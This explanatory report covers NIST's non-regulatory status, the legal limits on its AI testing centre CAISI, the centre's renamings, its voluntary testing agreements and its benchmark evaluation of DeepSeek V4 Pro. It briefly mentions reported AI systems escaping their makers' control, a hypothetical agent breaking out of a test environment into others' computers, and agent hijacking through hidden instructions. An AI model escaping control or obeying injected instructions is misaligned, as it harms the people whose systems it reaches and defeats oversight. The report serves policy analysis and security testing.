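# NIST's Non-Regulatory Status and the Powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

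## What NIST and CAISI are, and what "non-regulatory" means

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US measurement and standards agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, gave it its present name in 1988, and placed it in the Commerce Department. Since November 2023, NIST has also housed the federal government's main office for testing advanced AI models. That office has had three names in three years, and the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is still the most familiar.

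NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. CAISI's staff test models that developers agree to show them and models that anyone can download, and they write guidance that nobody has to follow. Pressure for firmer oversight has grown as companies have begun to run AI models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Donald Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Garance Burke of the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. CAISI is the obvious candidate to monitor them because it already employs the government's testers, but whether it could do so depends on what the law lets NIST do and who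 can change that.

### Measuring and regulating

Much of NIST's work is making measurements consistent. It calibrates instruments, broadcasts the official time, and sells standard reference materials, which are samples whose composition its scientists have carefully measured. One is peanut butter. Each jar comes with a certificate listing the amounts of fat, vitamins and other components, including aflatoxin, a poison that mould can leave in peanuts. A food company's laboratory tests a sample on its own equipment and compares the result with the certificate. If the two differ, something is wrong with the laboratory's instruments or method, and the staff can fix the problem before testing the company's products.

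The Food and Drug Administration, not NIST, regulates the peanut butter sold in shops. It treats peanut products with more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin as adulterated, and it can inspect factories and order companies to recall dangerous food. NIST is also concerned with this poison, but it has no power to act against a company.

CAISI's work is closer to a regulator's than NIST's work on reference peanut butter is, because CAISI's staff test the products themselves. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) described automated tests of how well models write software, reason and do mathematics. CAISI also assesses whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and tries to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Burke compared this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes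 the results and then prescribes national safety standards. CAISI can test an AI model if it has access, and can publish what it finds, but it cannot impose any requirements.

"Non-regulatory" means that an agency has no general power to make rules that bind private parties or to punish those who break them. Congress has occasionally given NIST stronger powers for specific tasks, but NIST mostly produces voluntary standards and guidelines. A voluntary standard is a technical specification or practice that nobody must follow unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes it binding. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide to finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems, is also voluntary, so a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

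NIST's process for drafting such guidance can look much like rulemaking, but companies have no legal duty to follow the result, though they may find it useful. For example, NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. A regulator would also publish a draft rule and invite comments, but its final rule would be legally binding.

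### Five supervisory powers

People who want an agency to "oversee" AI often mean different things, so it helps to break supervision into five powers.

| Power | A US regulator that holds it |
|---|---|
| To compel information | The Securities and Exchange Commission makes companies whose shares trade publicly file audited accounts every year. |
| To inspect or test without consent | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear power plant. |
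| To set binding rules | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards that new cars must meet. |
| To order a correction or halt | The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. |
| To penalise | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration fines employers whose workplaces break its rules. |

An agency can hold some of these powers without the others. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, can demand records and examine wreckage, but it cannot write safety rules or fine airlines. It makes recommendations, and other agencies decide whether to act on them. So there are options for AI between today's CAISI and a full regulator.

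CAISI holds none of the five. It gets information and access through voluntary agreements in which developers consent to let it test their models. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both models come from Chinese companies, but CAISI needed no agreement to test them because they are open-weight. The developers had published the files needed to run them, so anyone with enough computing power could have done the same. A power to test without consent would matter for models that companies keep on their own servers, especially those they have not yet released.

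### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, known as its statutory authority. Expertise and good intentions do not give it any more. The Supreme Court has long applied this principle, and in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) it held that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. If NIST's director demanded an AI company's test results, the company could decline, and NIST would have no legal claim to bring to court.

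A president cannot fill the gap alone either. The best-known case involves the Commerce Department. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a steelworkers' strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, because neither an Act of Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to take the mills. Truman could give Sawyer instructions, but those instructions could not give Sawyer rights over the owners' property.

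An executive order can, however, impose requirements on private companies when it uses power Congress has already given the president. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their safety tests. The authority to require those reports came from the 1950 Act, not from NIST's own statutes.

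An executive order with no such statute behind it usually commands officials but not companies. For example, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives officials many commands, with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. Trump told them to devise a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director had a consulting role. The order gave developers no commands. Officials were to design a voluntary framework through which a company "would be able to" show the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance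 of new models. The order could not have created a licensing scheme anyway without a statute to support it.

A president can decide what NIST works on, including the wording of its guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends more than 90 measures, and by NIST's count over 25 of them name NIST directly. One calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Following the framework is voluntary for companies, and a revision doesn't change that.

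### CAISI's three names

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order gave NIST a long list of work on AI safety, including guidelines for testing models, and the institute was to do much of it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. The institute lost the programme of work that Biden's order had set out, but it stayed open because its legal basis was a Commerce Secretary's decision, not the order.

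The next Secretary remade it. Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the date follows from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put out the day after. "Safety" went from the name, and Lutnick's tone was hostile to rules. The passage of his statement in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) opens with a complaint about "censorship and regulations". SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reproduced the tasks that the Commerce Department set for the centre, which was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. In outline, CAISI was to:

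- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and how the international competition stands;
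- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- work with other agencies on evaluations, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

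This list mentions regulation once, as something to resist. It doesn't task CAISI with approving models or checking that developers have kept their promises. The priorities in NIST's March 2026 presentation are similar: spreading AI through the economy, shaping foreign conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Security is a serious part of these priorities, but they cover a developer's conduct inside its own laboratory only where the developer invites CAISI in or chooses to take its advice.

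The third name dates from the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name*, but not statutes. The order gives the new term the same meaning that AI already has in federal law, and existing regulations and contracts need not change. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

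CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Commerce Department appears to have issued no separate order or announcement for the change, so its date has to be inferred. CAISI's staff were still using the old name when they assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The new name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) by 12 October. The renaming therefore almost certainly happened within two weeks of the order and because of it.

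The order was probably not the whole instruction, though. It concerns the words that agencies use in documents, and simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody chose to change the title further. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on 6 December that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

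As of early December 2026, no Act of Congress had created the centre, although a bill would put it into law. Raimondo set up the office and Lutnick "re-established" it, in NIST's words, each acting as head of the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. A later Secretary could rename it again, give it different work or close it, subject to any conditions Congress attaches to the department's money. But no Secretary can give CAISI a power that the department lacks. The department has some compulsory powers, but Congress granted most of them for other purposes, and other bureaus exercise them.

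## What NIST's statutes allow and what they leave out

NIST's powers come mainly from its organic act, the 1901 statute that created the agency. Congress has amended the act many times, and it now makes up chapter 7 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The most important sections for AI are section 272, which lists NIST's general functions, and section 278h-1, which Congress added at the start of 2021 to cover AI.

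### The Bureau of 1901

*An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901) turned a small Treasury office for weights and measures into a national laboratory. The Bureau was to keep the country's official standards, compare them with the standards used by factories, laboratories and schools, and build new ones when necessary. It was also to test and calibrate measuring instruments, solve problems connected with standards, and determine physical constants and the properties of materials where nobody else had accurate enough data.

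Congress then listed the Bureau's customers: the federal government, state and city governments, and any scientific society, school, firm or individual in the United States whose work required standards. Section 3 refers to "requests for the services of the bureau", and under section 8 everyone except the federal and state governments paid a fee. A manufacturer who doubted a thermometer could pay the Bureau to check it, but manufacturers who did not use the service had no duties to the Bureau.

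The Act set the staff at 14 people, from a director paid $5,000 a year to a labourer paid $600. They included physicists, chemists, an engineer and a watchman, but no inspectors.

Most of the list of customers NIST may serve is still law, in section 273, the U.S. Code's *Functions; for whom exercised* (2024). Congress added friendly countries and international organisations in 1972. NIST can test things its customer does not own, so CAISI's staff can assess DeepSeek's open-weight models for the US government. But section 273 does not give NIST the right to obtain a model that its maker has not released.

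### Help for industry and private standards

In 1988 Congress, worried about foreign competition in manufacturing, renamed the Bureau and gave it a second job, helping American companies compete. Under section 271 of the U.S. Code, NIST was to remain the country's lead laboratory for measurement, but it was also to help companies profit from advanced technology and to join industry and universities in research. Congress listed public safety among several things that NIST's measurements "underpin", but it did not tell NIST to protect the public from dangerous products.

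The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, moved NIST further from rule-writing. Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States, usually through committees of engineers from the companies concerned. The Act directed NIST to coordinate federal agencies' use of these private standards. It also directed NIST to coordinate governments' checks that products meet a standard, known as conformity assessment, with private checks, to remove needless duplication and complexity. Neither task gave NIST authority over the private bodies.

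Later amendments, in 2017 and 2022, followed the same pattern, giving NIST more ways to advise and make deals but no power to command a company. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), Congress removed the 1901 function of comparing other people's standards with the government's in January 2017. In its place, NIST now helps federal agencies share information about standards. The same law made the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, the president's principal adviser on standards policy. In 2022 Congress widened NIST's power to make contracts, letting it use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary forms of contract and grant.

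### The verbs of section 272

Section 272 of the U.S. Code begins by broadly authorizing the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". It then lists 13 functions and 32 activities through which NIST may carry them out. Nearly all are things that NIST's staff do themselves or with a willing partner. The table sorts the main ones by the supervisory power each comes closest to.

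| Verbs | What NIST may do | Nearest supervisory power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile, evaluate, publish | Gather and publish technical data that people need and cannot get elsewhere | To compel information | A duty on anyone to hand over data |
| Test, study, investigate | Test measuring instruments, and study computers, materials and radiation | To inspect or test without consent | A right to enter premises or take a product |
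| Develop, support, facilitate | Write guidelines and help industry to write standards | To set binding rules | A duty to follow them |
| Certify | Vouch for measuring instruments and reference materials | To order a correction or halt | A law that stops companies selling without a certificate |
| Assist, advise, cooperate, coordinate | Help companies, states, federal agencies and foreign governments | None | All five powers |

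Section 272 gives NIST nothing close to the fifth power, the power to penalise. NIST could end an agreement with a company or decline to certify its instrument, but the section provides for no fines and no licences that NIST could revoke.

The word "inspection" appears once, in a clause that allows NIST to cooperate with the states on weights and measures laws. State and local inspectors check shop scales and petrol pumps and have legal authority over the shopkeepers. NIST helps the states agree on methods.

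Even "test" has a narrower meaning in Section 272 than CAISI's work might suggest. The section allows NIST to test measuring apparatus and computer interfaces, and to develop "methods for testing" systems in general, but it has no clause about evaluating a company's finished software. CAISI's evaluations therefore rest on a combination of clauses, including those on testing methods, computer research, advice to government and cooperation with industry. This reading is reasonable, and a developer who has agreed to a test has little reason to challenge it, but it would be a much weaker basis for testing a model against the developer's wishes.

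Publication is probably the strongest pressure that NIST can apply under section 272. A poor result in a CAISI report may embarrass a developer or drive away its customers, and the section gives developers no veto. But publication is optional, because the section uses the word "may". CAISI stopped releasing its reports in 2026, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. They could criticise the halt, but section 272 did not require CAISI to resume publishing.

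### The AI section

Congress enacted section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act's definition of AI, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, is broad and includes machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". An AI agent that edits a company's files or makes payments on the company's behalf easily fits this definition, so NIST doesn't need a new one to work on agents.

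Under the section's opening provisions, NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI, support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying it, and support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias. These duties bind only NIST. If NIST neglected them, Congress could complain, but no developer would have violated them.

The director may also support research, best practices and voluntary standards on subjects close to what an AI supervisor would want to know. These include the safety, security and control of AI systems, their ability to withstand attacks, "auditing mechanisms", and documentation of how developers train and test their models, including the results. The director may add any other area he considers critical to trustworthy AI.

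But these are subjects for research and standards. NIST may work out how an auditor should examine a model, but it may not send an auditor. It may also design a form for developers to record their test results, but it can't require them to fill it in. CAISI's draft on measuring uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a good example of the work Congress had in mind, since the statute itself uses the phrase "best practices."

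In 2022 Congress added testbeds, controlled environments in which researchers can study how AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST is to run them in coordination with other agencies, companies and universities, as appropriate. Again, Congress did not require anyone to submit a system, so NIST has to persuade people to take part.

In a separate subsection, Congress gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", working with other public and private organisations. The framework had to contain standards and procedures for building trustworthy systems, judging whether they are trustworthy, and reducing their risks. Congress also told NIST to define terms such as "transparency" and "robustness", to provide case studies, and to update the framework periodically. NIST published it on 26 January 2023,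 a few weeks late.

Because the framework is voluntary by statute, NIST could not make it compulsory by issuing a stricter edition, and a president could not order NIST to do so. Section 278h-1 would not prevent another body with its own legal powers, such as a state legislature, from requiring companies to follow the framework.

Congress also authorised $64 million for this work for fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025. An authorisation is a ceiling or a target, and Congress must still appropriate the money. The section gives no figure for later years, but NIST's duties under it have no end date.

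### Missing powers and forbidden ones

Most of NIST's limits come from powers Congress never granted it. A federal agency needs a grant of power before it can act, and sections 272 and 278h-1 neither authorize NIST to demand documents from an AI company nor forbid it to. Such a gap is fairly easy to fill, because a company can agree to hand over the documents, or Congress can pass a new statute requiring it to without amending the existing ones. Congress has done this for particular problems, for instance by giving NIST subpoena power to investigate building collapses.

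Another statute may already supply a power that NIST's own statutes leave out. The Biden administration's reporting rule for AI developers, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act, and nothing in NIST's organic act forbade such a rule.

An express prohibition is harder to overcome, because it may apply even when the agency has good reasons and the company consents. The most important one dates from December 2014. That February, NIST had published its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In December, Congress gave the work a permanent basis, now section 272(c)(15), and attached conditions in section 272(e).

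Under these conditions, NIST's director must seek an approach that operators can adopt voluntarily. The director must not "prescribe or otherwise require" specific solutions, specific technology products or services, or particular ways of designing, developing or manufacturing them. The framework also must not conflict with or replace regulators' requirements.

Congress added a use restriction covering all information that anyone gives NIST for its work on the Cybersecurity Framework. No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use that information to regulate any entity, including companies other than the one that supplied it. Congress wanted companies to talk openly about their weaknesses, which they would be reluctant to do if a regulator might see what they said.

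If a water company told NIST about three break-ins to its computers to help improve the framework, the Environmental Protection Agency could not use that account as grounds for new demands on the company, or on a neighbouring utility with the same weakness. The text contains no exception for a company that consents. But if another law already required the company to report the break-ins to a regulator, it would still have to do so, because Congress specified that the restriction does not change existing reporting requirements.

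This restriction applies only to information that companies provide for work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, not to CAISI's work in general, and section 278h-1 has no equivalent. A developer that sent CAISI its results on whether a model could help make a biological weapon would have to rely on its agreement with CAISI and on general laws that protect trade secrets. NIST published a draft in December 2025 that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. If a developer supplied a log of an AI agent's cyberattack for that project, the restriction would probably protect it, but it probably would not protect the same log supplied for a CAISI evaluation. A pending House bill, H.R. 9363, contains a use restriction written for AI.

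The only express prohibition in section 278h-1 is that the AI framework must not "prescribe or otherwise require" specific technology products or services. Congress did not repeat its 2014 cybersecurity bans on requiring specific solutions or particular methods of design. This omission does not let the framework require developers to build models in a certain way, because a missing ban does not create a power, and the framework is voluntary. The difference could matter if Congress later made NIST a regulator of AI, because Congress would have fewer old prohibitions to repeal for AI than for cybersecurity.

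### Could CAISI demand a developer's incident logs?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a private company's test environment and gets into other people's computers. NIST's director writes to the company on CAISI's behalf, demanding the incident logs and the results of the safety tests it ran beforehand. The company's lawyers ask which law obliges it to reply.

The director might start with section 272(c)(27), which lets NIST compile and publish data "from other sources" that are important to the public and not available elsewhere. The logs fit that description fairly well. But the clause covers what NIST may do with data once it has them, and doesn't require the other sources to provide any.

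Section 278h-1(b) comes closer to supporting the director because it refers to documentation of testing processes and results, which is demanded in the letter, but it allows the director only to support research, best practices and voluntary standards for such documentation. Subsection (e) weakens the director's case further. In it, Congress addressed how industry should share data with federal agencies for AI research, and told NIST to write guidance on "voluntary data sharing arrangements".

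The director's last option is the power to make contracts, which both sections grant. If the company has signed an agreement that promises incident logs, NIST can ask the company to honour it. The obligation would come from that agreement, and its wording would determine how much NIST could ask for. A company that had signed nothing could ignore the letter, and NIST would have no statutory penalty to impose.

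In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. White House officials finished it in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Whatever its details, a voluntary framework cannot make the demand in the director's letter binding.

### How far the broad phrases stretch

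A Commerce Secretary who wanted those logs might try to get them by regulation. The statutory basis would be section 277, the U.S. Code's *Regulations* (2024), which has hardly changed since 1901. It requires the Secretary to make regulations on fees, the accuracy of standards that people submit for checking, the sealing of standards, the handling of money, and "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this chapter into effect".

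The Secretary would argue, roughly, that Congress told NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI, that nobody can write a good standard for preventing incidents without knowing how incidents happen, and that only the developers have the logs. A rule that makes them report would therefore be necessary for carrying the chapter into effect. The Secretary would also cite section 272, which allows "all actions necessary and appropriate", and section 271, which mentions public safety.

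Courts have sometimes read clauses like section 277 broadly. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Reserve rule that made more sellers disclose the terms of instalment sales. The Federal Reserve had relied on its general power to carry out the purposes of the Truth in Lending Act, and the Court asked only whether the rule was reasonably related to those purposes. But the rule extended a disclosure duty that Congress had already imposed on lenders and backed with penalties. NIST's organic act imposes no duty on AI developers that a Secretary could extend.

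The wording of section 277 also weakens the Secretary's position. Everything it lists concerns people who bring their business to NIST, and a court would probably read "such other matters" the same way. The section doesn't mention enforcement, as Congress did when it wanted NIST to police something. A 1916 law on lime barrels, also in the U.S. Code, has NIST's director make rules "for the enforcement of" the barrel requirements.

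The Supreme Court read a broad phrase narrowly in this way in a 2021 case about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency had suspended evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic under a law that allowed regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The law's next sentence listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Most of the justices concluded that the list showed what kind of measure Congress had meant, and that a nationwide halt to evictions was far outside it. Section 277 would be a much weaker basis for a new system of AI supervision, because the CDC at least had the power to make and enforce health rules.

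The Secretary also could not count on a court deferring to the Commerce Department's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Because Congress called for voluntary data sharing in section 278h-1, they would very likely refuse to read a general clause from 1901 as authorizing compulsory sharing. Even if the rule survived, the organic act sets no fine for violating the rule.

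The catch-all at the end of section 272(c) does not authorize NIST to give orders to companies, because it covers "other activities similar to those specified" and none of the 31 activities listed before it involves giving such orders.

These broad phrases let NIST take up new subjects without waiting for Congress. By 1914 the Bureau had found that it practically had to rewrite the functions in its organic act, according to *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*, an official NIST history. CAISI is a recent example. No statute mentions it, and NIST's general clauses still cover most of what it does. NIST has even more freedom in making agreements. Since 2022, section 272(b)(4) has allowed it to enter "other transactions" on whatever terms it considers appropriate, provided that they serve the purposes of the chapter. CAISI could use that clause to ask for incident logs, advance access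 to models or regular inspections, and a developer that agreed would be bound by the agreement.

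## How CAISI tests models by agreement

By May 2026 CAISI had announced testing agreements with five American developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government testers examine models before the public can use them, which is roughly the access a statute would give a regulator. Unlike a statute, though, they cover only the developers that sign. CAISI's ability to enforce them depends on terms that are mostly secret.

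### What the companies signed

NIST announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. They would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these two as not legally binding. If so, either company could have stopped sharing models at any time without breaking a contract.

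On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, and they allow testing in classified facilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. Its members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026).

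NIST did not say what legal form the May 2026 agreements take. With some other partners, CAISI has used cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts for a federal laboratory and an outside partner to do research together. The 1986 law that authorises CRADAs protects the partner's trade secrets and lets the laboratory keep joint results confidential for up to five years. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has had a CRADA with CAISI since February 2025, and NIST lists another with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. If the May 2026 agreements are CRADAs, a developer that broke a promise in one would be breaching a contract, although such contracts commonly let either side leave at short notice.

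NIST announced all five agreements without releasing their texts. Outsiders therefore do not know:

- how long before release a developer must provide a model, or whether it must do so at all;
- whether CAISI is entitled to a version without safeguards;
- what CAISI may pass on to other agencies, and what those agencies may do with it;
- whether the developer can review, delay or veto a published report;
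- whether the developer must report incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment;
- how either side can end the agreement.

### From signature to release

A developer can refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI, in which case CAISI has to wait until the model is released and test it as any customer could. CAISI persuades developers to sign mainly by offering useful tests. Most of a company's staff lack the security clearances needed to know which details about a nuclear or chemical weapon are dangerous, while a government evaluator can check the model's answers against classified information.

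After signing an agreement, the developer gives CAISI access to the model. NIST has not said whether developers usually hand over the model's files or let CAISI staff query it on the company's servers. It says developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version would refuse most questions about making nerve agents, so testing it mainly measures how well it refuses. Attackers sometimes get around refusals, and testing a version without safeguards shows what they could get from the model.

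If the developer offers only the ordinary version, CAISI can ask for the other version, but it can insist only if a binding agreement promises it. Delay is harder to deal with than refusal. A developer could send the model three days before release and still truthfully say that it gave the government early access. CAISI cannot postpone the release, so its staff would have to drop the slower tests.

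CAISI chooses the tests, sometimes with outside help. Under its CRADA, Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's staff said the government had picked chemistry. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to a widely circulated test.

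CAISI then takes its findings to the developer. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker could have combined them with a trick to hijack the agent and taken control of the computer session it was working in. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. The process worked well in this case because the testers found holes the company had missed and the company wanted to fix them.

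The developer decides how to respond to CAISI's findings. NIST describes the purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot require a developer to change a model. If its staff found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer wanted to release the model anyway, they could warn the company, the Commerce Secretary and the other agencies on the taskforce, but any order to stop would have to come from an agency with the legal power to give one. A developer that disliked the findings could also withdraw from the agreement. CAISI would then receive no more models from that developer, but it would keep what it had already learned, subject to any confidentiality terms in the agreement.

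The public usually learns little about these tests. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but it has published only a handful. In late 2024, the American and British institutes voluntarily issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The original agreements with the two companies did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

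### Testing a model without its maker's consent

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation it published on 1 May 2026. Its staff ran the model on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check their setup, they first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a well-known science test.

CAISI (2026) then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Five of the nine benchmarks show the pattern.

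| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

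DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests of science questions and software repairs. It fell well behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which few outsiders have seen. It also fell behind on the hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek had reported that the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

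The eight-month figure comes from a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. An examiner can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from which questions each pupil answered correctly. CAISI treats models as pupils and tasks as questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight and converted the capabilities to a scale on which a gain of 200 points triples the odds of success.

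DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. To convert score differences into months, CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models against their release dates and compared the trends for the best American and Chinese models.

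The private tests are the strongest part of the evaluation because DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them, but outsiders cannot check them. The test set-up also affects the scores. CAISI ran the longer tasks with a simple agent program and a fixed budget, and noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Because it treated every model the same way, the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

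CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the nearest American equivalent in ability and price. It found DeepSeek cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

This evaluation measured only what the model can do and what it costs. An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, also covered security. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI could not learn about DeepSeek's conduct as a company from either evaluation, because the published files do not include its incident logs, its internal safety tests or the model it is training now. A bad result also could not undo the release, since anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

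### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order to try to make early access to closed models more regular. It put the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) in charge of the new programme, with the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order does not name CAISI.

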